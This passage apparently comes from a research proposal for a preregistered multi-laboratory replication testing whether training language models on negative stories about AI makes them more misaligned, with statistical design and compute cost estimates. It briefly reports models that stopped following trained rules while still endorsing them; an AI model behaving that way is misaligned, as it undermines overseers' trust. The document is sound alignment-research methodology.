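| Failed runs | Exclude a run only if its training error passes a set limit, before anyone tests it for misalignment | Dropping a run because of its misalignment rate |
| Manipulation check | The model expects the misaligned ending in at least 80% of unseen negative documents | Deciding afterwards whether the training "worked" |
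| Smallest effect that matters | 5 percentage points | Calling a tiny effect important, or a large one trivial |
| Analysis code | One fixed version, already tested on simulated results | Changing the statistics after seeing the data |
| Publication | Every laboratory's results, by a fixed date | Shelving an unwelcome result |

Each further claim needs its own primary contrast. The laboratories can still report any other comparison, as long as they label it exploratory.

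The checkpoint rule matters because alignment scores don't move steadily in one direction. On the original questions, the score of OpenAI's model trained on negative documents rose and then fell during reinforcement learning, while the other two models' scores stayed level or fell slightly. So the gap between the models depended on when OpenAI measured it. Choosing the questions afterwards can matter just as much, as the lower rate on Betley's 48 preregistered questions showed.

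*TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of language models that classify conflicts between Chinese laws, shows how to commit to a set of runs in advance. It registered 18 runs on the Open Science Framework, a public site that records when a file arrived, and promised not to add more. It also tied the random seeds to a checksum of the registered file, so nobody could try several seeds and keep the best ones.

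Some runs will go wrong, as two of the ten largest PolyPythias runs did. With three runs per arm, one run that lands 8 points away from the other two shifts that arm's average by almost 3 points. Whoever decides whether to exclude a run should not know which arm it belongs to. The protocol also needs a limit on exclusions, since Vohs's ego-depletion project lost 30% of its participants to its own exclusion rules. For example, if more than a fifth of the runs fail, the main analysis could include every run.

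### Did the model learn the documents?

After the 2016 replication, Baumeister and Vohs objected that its first task had not depleted anyone's self-control. After a null result, supporters of self-fulfilling misalignment could similarly say that the models had barely absorbed the documents. A manipulation check can settle that question before anyone knows which side the answer would help.

The organisers could hold back a few hundred documents from each set, cut each one off just before the AI acts, and measure which ending the model assigns a higher probability. A model trained on negative documents should assign the higher probability to misaligned endings much more often than a model trained on neutral ones. Laboratories should run the check straight after midtraining and again after post-training.

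If the model never learned to expect misaligned endings, its behaviour is weak evidence about the hypothesis. If it learned to expect them but later stopped, post-training removed the effect. If it still expects other AI systems to misbehave but its own behaviour is no worse, that is evidence against the hypothesis. This last result is quite possible, because the models Baines and colleagues trained could still describe and endorse the Charter's rules after they stopped following them.

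Laboratories should report failed validity checks separately from failed replications. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a preregistered study of which rules models keep during pretraining, marks each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if a validity check fails, and the team never reclassifies it as passed or failed. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) similarly registered "premise not met" as a possible result.

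### When is an effect too small to matter?

An ordinary significance test can show that an effect probably isn't zero, but it can't show that an effect is absent, since small experiments often miss real ones. Equivalence testing deals with this by making researchers show that any effect is smaller than a limit they set in advance. If that limit is Δ (delta), they must reject two possibilities, that the effect is Δ or more and that it is −Δ or less:

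(Δ − estimate) / SE > t and (estimate + Δ) / SE > t

SE is the standard error of the pooled effect, and t is the critical value for a one-sided 5% test, which is 2.13 with five laboratories. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail.

The organisers can't derive Δ statistically, so they could ask developers how large an effect would have to be for them to change their training data. The answer will probably differ between claims. A small benefit might justify adding positive documents, but not the much harder job of filtering a whole pretraining collection.

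The choice of Δ also determines how many laboratories the project needs, and a project that doesn't calculate this number first could easily spend its whole budget on an inconclusive result. With the values assumed earlier, five laboratories with three runs per arm would give a standard error of 2.0 points, so the 90% interval would extend about 4.2 points to each side. The project could then show that an effect is smaller than 5 points only if its estimate fell within about 0.8 points of zero. If the true effect were exactly zero, this would happen only about 40% of the time. Spreading the same 30 runs across 15 laboratories would raise the chance to nearly 80%.

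*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) comes close to this approach in machine learning. It describes experiments in which the team trained pairs of models, counted the pairs that differed by no more than a tolerance fixed in advance, and calculated a 95% bound on the proportion that agreed. This can require many training runs. To show with 95% confidence that more than 80% of pairs agree, a team would need 14 pairs, or 28 runs, all within the tolerance.

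The next table applies a limit of 5 points to invented results from five laboratories.

| Outcome | Pooled effect | 90% interval | Variation between laboratories | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | +12 | 8 to 16 | No more than chance | The documents raise misalignment by enough to matter |
| Too small to matter | +0.5 | −3.5 to 4.5 | No more than chance | Under this protocol, any average effect is below 5 points |
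| Inconclusive | +4 | −1 to 9 | No more than chance | The effect could be zero or large enough to matter, so the project needs more laboratories |
| Different across laboratories | +6 | −3 to 15 | Much more than chance | The effect depends on the recipe, so the next step is to find out why |

An interval from 1 to 8 would also be inconclusive, because it would show that the effect is probably real but not whether it is large enough to matter. An interval entirely below −5 would show a clear effect in the opposite direction, which is possible because Tice and colleagues' main negative-text model behaved better than the unfiltered one after post-training.

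The last two rows have similar intervals but need different responses. Suppose the five laboratories in the last row found effects of −4, −2, 6, 14 and 16 points. Cochran's Q would be about 31, whereas chance alone would give about 4. More runs of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of an average that describes most of the laboratories poorly. The protocol should therefore require analysts to check the variation between laboratories before they interpret the pooled effect.

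### Agreeing on where the effect must appear

Supporters of a hypothesis can always attribute a null result to a hidden moderator. After its own null results, OpenAI offered three reasonable ideas for further research: 340 million tokens might have been too few, other kinds of documents might work better, and adding the text earlier might have a more lasting effect. But in Tice and colleagues' base models, adding the text later had a larger effect. A supporter could therefore blame a null result on timing whether a lab added the text early or late.

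Before training begins, supporters and sceptics could each sign a short statement of what they predict or what evidence would persuade them. A supporter might predict that any model with at least 7 billion parameters, given 500 million tokens of negative documents in midtraining, will be at least 5 points more misaligned after post-training on conversations. A sceptic might agree to accept the hypothesis if a gap of that size survives a stated amount of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Alex Turner and the AI Futures Project would be natural signatories, since they have already argued opposite sides in public.

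Supporters weaken their case if they name very narrow conditions. For example, if they say the effect appears only when negative documents make up half of the last training stage, they can no longer claim that scattered stories on the web make models misaligned. Sceptics also weaken their case if they demand a test so extreme that no developer would ever train a model that way.

The laboratories can't test every combination of model size, amount of text and post-training. They could instead add one arm in which supporters of the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis choose all three settings within the budget. If the effect doesn't appear there, supporters will find it hard to blame the settings. If it appears there but not in the main experiment, the laboratories can change one setting at a time to find out which matters.

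### What machine learning has tried

Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* that most machine learning experiments are exploratory but look like tests of a fixed hypothesis. They mention preregistration as an encouraging first step. According to *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had reviewers judge experimental plans before any results existed, and a later workshop did the same.

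*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a short template for studies that predict outcomes from data. It gives an example of how much an unregistered choice can matter. A model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts do. When the same kind of model predicts the number of reposts, it explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the first result and present it as a success.

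Hofman and colleagues' preregistration template has two stages. Researchers register the question, data, measures and comparisons before they train anything, then register again before they use the test data. In a small interview study, machine-learning researchers tried the template on an example task, and Hofman and colleagues thought several of them might have overestimated their model's accuracy without it. A coordinated replication could use the same two stages. After training, but before the organisers release the private test questions, each laboratory would register a list of its finished runs, exclusions and manipulation-check results.

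Preregistration remains uncommon in language research, according to *TypedCSIP*, but several teams used it in 2026. The most useful example for a training experiment is *Natural Ungrokking*, which froze its predictions under a public version label and added later changes as dated amendments. It also trained models with three extra seeds and left them untested for use in a later replication.

Open projects can do something similar at a much larger scale. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes Marin as an "open lab" that shares its code, data, settings and training logs. Marin records each experiment in a public GitHub entry, and its guidelines define an experiment as a test of a hypothesis. In May 2026, Percy Liang reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team had forecast a final loss (prediction error) of 2.252 before it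 started training a 129-billion-parameter model. The actual loss was lower.

That was good news about the model, but the forecast had no stated margin, so its accuracy is hard to judge. The forecast was also about prediction error, which is much easier to forecast than behaviour. Still, it shows that a team can register a prediction in public before a very large training run.

### Checking what a team really registered

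In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 86% of their attempts to replicate a set of psychology findings had succeeded, and they credited the use of preregistration, large samples and other careful methods. The Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration and whose executive director was a co-author, welcomed the paper as a sign that such reforms were working.

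The journal retracted it in 2024. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer had pointed out that the project was not originally meant to study replicability, and that the authors had not preregistered the replicability analyses, despite claiming they had. In its retraction notice, the journal agreed that the preregistration was missing and added that the authors had selected measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

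In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the case for the journal. Hullman is a computer scientist who helped write the 2023 template for predictive modelling. According to the paper, the pilot studies were also preregistered, but she looked for those preregistrations and found only a handful. Two earlier reviewers had complained that the paper gave too little detail about the pilots. A commenter on Hullman's post wondered whether some of the 17 authors had thought hard about what was really preregistered, and which of them would have wanted to tell the other 16 to stop.

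A coordinated replication would have many authors, so one named person outside the participating laboratories should compare the draft report with the registered protocol and mark each main result as registered, changed or new. Software may not be a good substitute yet. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* reports a failed attempt to enforce its registration rules automatically while the work was under way.

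The checker also needs a date for the plan that the laboratories can't alter. For example, the plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* has a freeze time of 09:16:03 on 26 October 2026, but only the team's private repository records it. The team also published a checksum, but that can't show when the team wrote the plan. The paper acknowledges this. Depositing the plan with an independent registry would easily solve the problem.

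### Who would take part?

Replication brings little credit in machine learning. Herrmann and colleagues agree with critics that researchers in the field see little value in experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application, though they note that some newer journals, such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, explicitly welcome replication studies. A journal or conference could help by accepting the protocol before training starts, as psychology journals do for registered replication reports.

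Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. Geodesic Research, the non-profit organisation behind Tice and colleagues' study, says that Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* lacks the detail others would need to replicate the research. Geodesic stayed independent of the large developers partly so that it could publish everything. Its advisers include Turner at Google DeepMind, Tomek Korbak at OpenAI and Alex Cloud at Anthropic, so the likely participants already have informal links. But Turner proposed the hypothesis and Korbak led OpenAI's test of it, so the project would also need people with less stake in the result.

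A developer could take part without publishing its training recipe. It would add the shared documents to its own midtraining, run every arm, and report the differences between arms and a few basic facts, such as the rough size of the model and whether post-training included reinforcement learning. An outside body such as AISI could run the tests, so nobody would have to rely on the developer's own scores. The organisers might not be able to explain why that developer's result differed from the others, but they would learn whether the effect appears under the kind of recipe that produces widely used models. The developer would have to agree before training that the results will be published, because its lawyers could otherwise block an embarrassing result.

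Speed also matters, because a project that spent two years repeating the original pretraining experiment might answer a question that developers no longer ask. Tice and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters. Geodesic Research has since moved mostly to Nemotron 3 Super, an openly available model with 120 billion parameters, and is giving up full pretraining runs. It found that midtraining works well enough, and developers told it that midtraining changes are easier to adopt. Pretraining would still be necessary to test whether ordinary web text does harm, but midtraining is a better place to test the effect of added documents.

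The organisers could also register a rule for choosing models instead of a list of names. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recommends fixing the analysis before the model for the final test exists. Prompts that push one model towards a desired result often fail on another, so researchers can't easily tune their study to a model that nobody has released. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new model qualifies, and it should cover what happens if a company withdraws a model. For a training experiment, it might specify the newest base model below a certain size with downloadable weights and searchable training data. Laboratories could then repeat the protocol on each new generation of models and see whether the effect grows or shrinks.

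## What would the training runs cost?

Sixty training runs would cost about $3.3 million in computing if each included full pretraining. They would cost about $330,000 if the laboratories repeated only midtraining, and about $41,000 if the laboratories trained existing base models on another billion tokens. These figures assume that five laboratories each run four arms, with three runs per arm, the number used in the earlier examples. Models in the four arms would train on negative, positive or neutral text about AI, or on unrelated text. Adding the two arms about human conduct would raise every total by half.

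### Checking the original figure

Tice and colleagues used 256 Nvidia GH200s, each of which pairs an H100-class graphics processor (GPU) with an ordinary processor. Training one model from start to finish took about 20,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. That is a little over three days on all 256 chips.

A common rule of thumb provides a check:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

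Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for running the model, and the other four are for working out how to adjust the weights. For 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, the total is about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Spread over 20,000 GPU-hours, that is about 316 trillion operations per second on each chip, or about a third of an H100's peak speed. Large training runs often reach between a third and a half of peak speed, so 20,000 GPU-hours is believable.

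However, Tice and colleagues report a measured speed of about 449 trillion operations per second, at which the run would take only 14,000 hours, not 20,000. Post-training explains about 200 hours of the difference. The rule also leaves out some of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the passage but probably adds no more than 2,000 hours for a model of this size. Restarts, idle chips and rounding may explain the rest. Organisers should budget for 20,000 hours and treat 14,000 as a target for good engineering.

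### From GPU-hours to dollars

Training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Midtraining on 50 billion tokens therefore takes about 1,820 hours per run, and continued training on 1 billion takes about 36 hours. The midtraining figure may be a little low because that stage uses longer passages.

The 20,000 hours already include post-training, but the estimates for the two shorter designs do not. Training on sample conversations covers about 4 billion tokens, which takes 145 hours at the same speed. Training on pairs of answers took five hours on six B200s, a newer and faster chip, equivalent to perhaps 70 H100-hours. Together, the two stages add about 210 hours per run.

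| Design | Training per run | Post-training per run | All 60 runs | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Cost at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining | 20,000 hours | Included | 1.2 million hours | $3.3 million | $4.2 million |
| Midtraining only | 1,820 hours | 210 hours | 122,000 hours | $330,000 | $430,000 |
| Continued training | 36 hours | 210 hours | 15,000 hours | $41,000 | $53,000 |

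In the cheapest design, post-training takes nearly six times as long as the training under study. Without post-training, all 60 runs would cost about $6,000. A laboratory could therefore cheaply check that its models learn what the documents say before paying for anything else.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two hourly prices for mid-October 2026. An index of completed rentals from specialised cloud companies was $2.74, and the median advertised rate was $3.53. Tice and colleagues assumed $1.75 an hour to get their figure of $35,000 per model. At $2.74, the same run would cost about $55,000.

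Prices have changed a lot since their study. Contract prices for an H100 rose from $1.45–$1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April 2026, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. From February to April, companies had no H100s left to rent on demand. By late November, the market had a sudden surplus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A change of 50 cents an hour would change the cost of the full pretraining design by $600,000, but the cost of continued training by only $7,500.

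### Documents, tests and staff

Generating three sets of synthetic documents of 500 million tokens each would cost about $750 at the $500 per billion tokens that Tice and colleagues paid. Full pretraining needs about eleven times as much synthetic text, which would cost roughly $8,000 to generate. Having people check the documents would probably cost more than generating them.

The two-option questions are also cheap to run. Asking all 4,174 questions in eight formats means processing about 10 million tokens, which takes one H100 less than ten minutes. Open chat takes longer because the model has to write answers and a judge has to read them. Even ten GPU-hours per model would add only about $1,600 for 60 models, though long agentic tasks could cost much more. A reserve for failed runs is a more important addition, and setting aside an extra fifth would bring the midtraining design to about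 $400,000.

Staff could easily cost more than that. In a funding request on the site Manifund in early 2026, Geodesic Research budgeted about $330,000 to pay three researchers for six months. At that rate, one researcher in each of five laboratories would cost about $550,000 for six months. Geodesic already had about $500,000 worth of H100 time for the first quarter of the year and wrote, "Staffing, not compute, is our bottleneck."

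AI research agents could reduce staff costs by writing and testing training code, watching for failed runs and preparing the analysis. If they halved the staff time, the project would save $275,000, minus the cost of running the agents. That saving equals most of the computing budget for midtraining but only about 8% of the budget for full pretraining. Agents can't reduce the number of operations that a given model and dataset require, but they might save some GPU-hours by preventing crashes or making the code faster. Reaching 449 trillion operations per second throughout would cut the hours by about 30%.

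Agents could also weaken one benefit of using separate laboratories, because all five might end up with the same mistake if they used the same AI model to write their training code. At least two laboratories should use different agents, or have people write the parts that mix the data and score the answers.

### What late training can test

A test of added documents may not need all 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Tice and colleagues tested their models after every 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining and found that misalignment rates usually settled early. With a 10-billion-token stage, the 60 runs would cost about $94,000, including post-training. But a model saved partway through a long stage differs from one that has finished a short stage, because training normally makes smaller adjustments towards the end. A few pilot runs of each length would show whether shortening the stage changes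 the result.

Late training can't show whether ordinary web text makes models misaligned. By midtraining, a model has already been trained on 500 billion tokens, including a great deal about AI, and filtering the last 50 billion wouldn't undo that. The laboratories would have to pretrain models from scratch, leaving out negative portrayals of AI in one arm and neutral writing about AI in the other. Three runs per arm in each of five laboratories would make 30 runs, which would take 600,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1.6 million.

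A cheaper experiment could come first. Tice and colleagues released a model pretrained on filtered text, so other laboratories could restore some of the removed text during midtraining. They would train some copies on ordinary web pages that portray AI negatively and others on the same amount of neutral writing about AI. Thirty runs would cost about $170,000. Unlike the experiments with synthetic documents, this one would test the effect of text that people wrote.

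The drawback is that the model would be trained on all of this text late in training, when added documents had their largest effect on base models. A positive result might therefore overstate the effect of the same pages scattered through pretraining. A null result would be more useful, because it would make a large effect from scattered text less likely.

### Sharing base models

Most of the saving from midtraining comes from starting every arm with the same pretrained model. Tice and colleagues also saved money this way, by starting their unfiltered model from one that an earlier project had pretrained. But if all 60 runs start from one base model, nobody can tell whether another base model would have responded differently.

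The project could instead pretrain five base models, one in each laboratory, and start 12 midtraining runs from each. Pretraining would take about 91,000 GPU-hours, which brings the total to 213,000 GPU-hours, or about $580,000. That is less than a fifth of the cost of pretraining all 60 models separately. The results would also reflect differences between pretraining runs.

With one base model per laboratory, though, a difference between laboratories could come from the base model or the local procedure. To separate the two, each laboratory could use another laboratory's base model for one of its three runs per arm, at no extra computing cost.

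The laboratories could avoid pretraining by using open models from several developers. They would then have no control over the text about AI in each model's training data, and some models might have been trained on the test questions.

### How small can the models be?

Pretraining small models is a cheap way to look for an effect of filtering. By the same rule of thumb, pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 530 GPU-hours, or $1,450. Thirty runs would cost about $43,000.

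A null result from these models would be hard to interpret. Even the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored close to random guessing before post-training. If a smaller model can't follow the dilemmas, both arms will score near 50% regardless of how the training text affected them.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a recent paper, includes extremely cheap tests on a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. The researchers pretrained it on an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers, such as the first or the last item in a sequence. They labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", then studied how a preference for one spread between tasks. The artificial language gave them control over all the training data, but neither answer is harmful. A model like this can help explain how training on one task affects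 another, but it can't show how a story about a deceptive AI affects a model, because nothing in its language means deception.

Training costs may rise more slowly than model size. Nemotron 3 Super, the model that Geodesic Research now mostly uses, has 120 billion parameters but uses only about 12 billion of them for each token, so it needs about 1.7 times as many operations per token as a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Sixty midtraining runs of 50 billion tokens would take about 190,000 GPU-hours, or $520,000, before post-training. The real figure would probably be higher, because a laboratory has to split a model this large across many chips, which slows training. The laboratories could run agentic tests on the larger model, since Geodesic considers it about as capable as OpenAI's o4-mini.

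Realistic post-training could add a lot to this cost because it would include reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues left out. If a model generated 10 billion tokens of practice attempts during reinforcement learning, training on them would cost about a fifth as much as midtraining, and generating them would cost extra. The organisers should measure this cost in a pilot.

### A staged plan

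The laboratories could begin with the cheapest runs and pay for full pretraining only if a claim still looks plausible after the earlier stages. The costs below use the price of $2.74 an hour.

| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours | Cost | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training, with documents as half of the text | 60 | 15,000 | $41,000 | Whether concentrated documents change behaviour after post-training |
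| Midtraining, with documents as 1% of the text | 60 | 122,000 | $330,000 | Whether the effect holds when the documents are a small part of the text |
| Midtraining a filtered model on ordinary text about AI | 30 | 61,000 | $170,000 | Whether negative web text can raise misalignment |
| Full pretraining on filtered text | 30 | 600,000 | $1.6 million | Whether ordinary web text does raise misalignment |

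The first three stages would cost about $540,000, roughly a sixth of the cost of 60 full pretraining runs. The plan could start with one base model and use several in the second stage.

The organisers should register the rule for moving on before any training starts. For example, a claim about added documents could advance unless the 90% interval for its effect lies entirely between −5 and 5 points. The laboratories would then continue after an inconclusive result, and drop a claim only after showing that its effect was probably too small to matter. They should apply the rule to each claim separately, because a claim about positive documents might advance while one about negative documents does not.

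The first two stages test synthetic documents, so a failure there wouldn't show that years of human writing have no effect. The laboratories should decide whether to pay for filtered pretraining based only on the test with restored web text. A null result in that test would be a reason to spend the $1.6 million on something else, but it wouldn't disprove the claim about web text.

The first stage would also measure how much runs vary. With three runs in each of 20 groups (five laboratories with four arms), the laboratories could estimate the standard deviation between runs to within about 20–30%. The earlier calculations assumed 4 points. If the true figure were 2, one run per arm in each laboratory would be enough to match the precision of the original plan:

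SE = √(3²/5 + 2 × 2²/5) ≈ 1.8 points

The original plan, with three runs per arm, has a standard error of 2.0 points. The midtraining stage could then use 20 runs instead of 60 and save about $220,000, more than five times the cost of the first stage. But runs that start from the same base model do not capture variation from pretraining, so the organisers should not use this estimate to cut the number of full pretraining runs. They should also keep at least two runs per arm in a couple of laboratories, in case results vary more with midtraining than with continued training.

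Stopping early can also bias the final estimate. A claim is more likely to advance if chance made its effect look large in the first stage, so adding those results to the later ones would tend to exaggerate the effect. The laboratories should calculate the main estimate from the later runs only and report the first-stage results separately.

### Who has the compute?

The original study used 256 of the roughly 5,000 GH200 chips in Isambard, a British public supercomputer. The whole machine could finish 60 full pretraining runs in ten days, but the same runs would take more than six months on 256 chips. The midtraining design would take about 20 days on 256 chips.

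Few research groups could get a share that large. Geodesic's $500,000 worth of H100 time came from AISI. At $2.74 an hour, that sum buys about 180,000 GPU-hours, enough for the first two stages of the plan but for only nine full pretraining runs. Geodesic says it has since secured a compute partnership with AISI and a grant from Coefficient Giving, although the grant had not been finalized when Geodesic announced it. Geodesic also plans to acquire a smaller cluster of its own.

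Isambard supports research organisations based in the UK, so laboratories elsewhere would need a British partner or another source of computing time. The United States opened a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, and the EuroHPC programme gives European researchers time on shared supercomputers. Because every laboratory has to train at about the same time, separate applications could easily delay the project. It would be simpler for one funder to buy time for all five laboratories, and the midtraining design is cheap enough to make that realistic.

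Frontier developers have far more computing power. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish all 60 pretraining runs in about 12 hours if it used every chip. Persuading its managers to interrupt other work and publish the results would probably be harder than finding the chips.

The test of ordinary web text is the most expensive and the hardest to find a team for. Geodesic has the experience to run it but is switching from full pretraining to midtraining, which lets it work with larger and more capable models. That is a sensible choice for a small organisation that wants to influence developers, but it leaves no obvious team to run the test.
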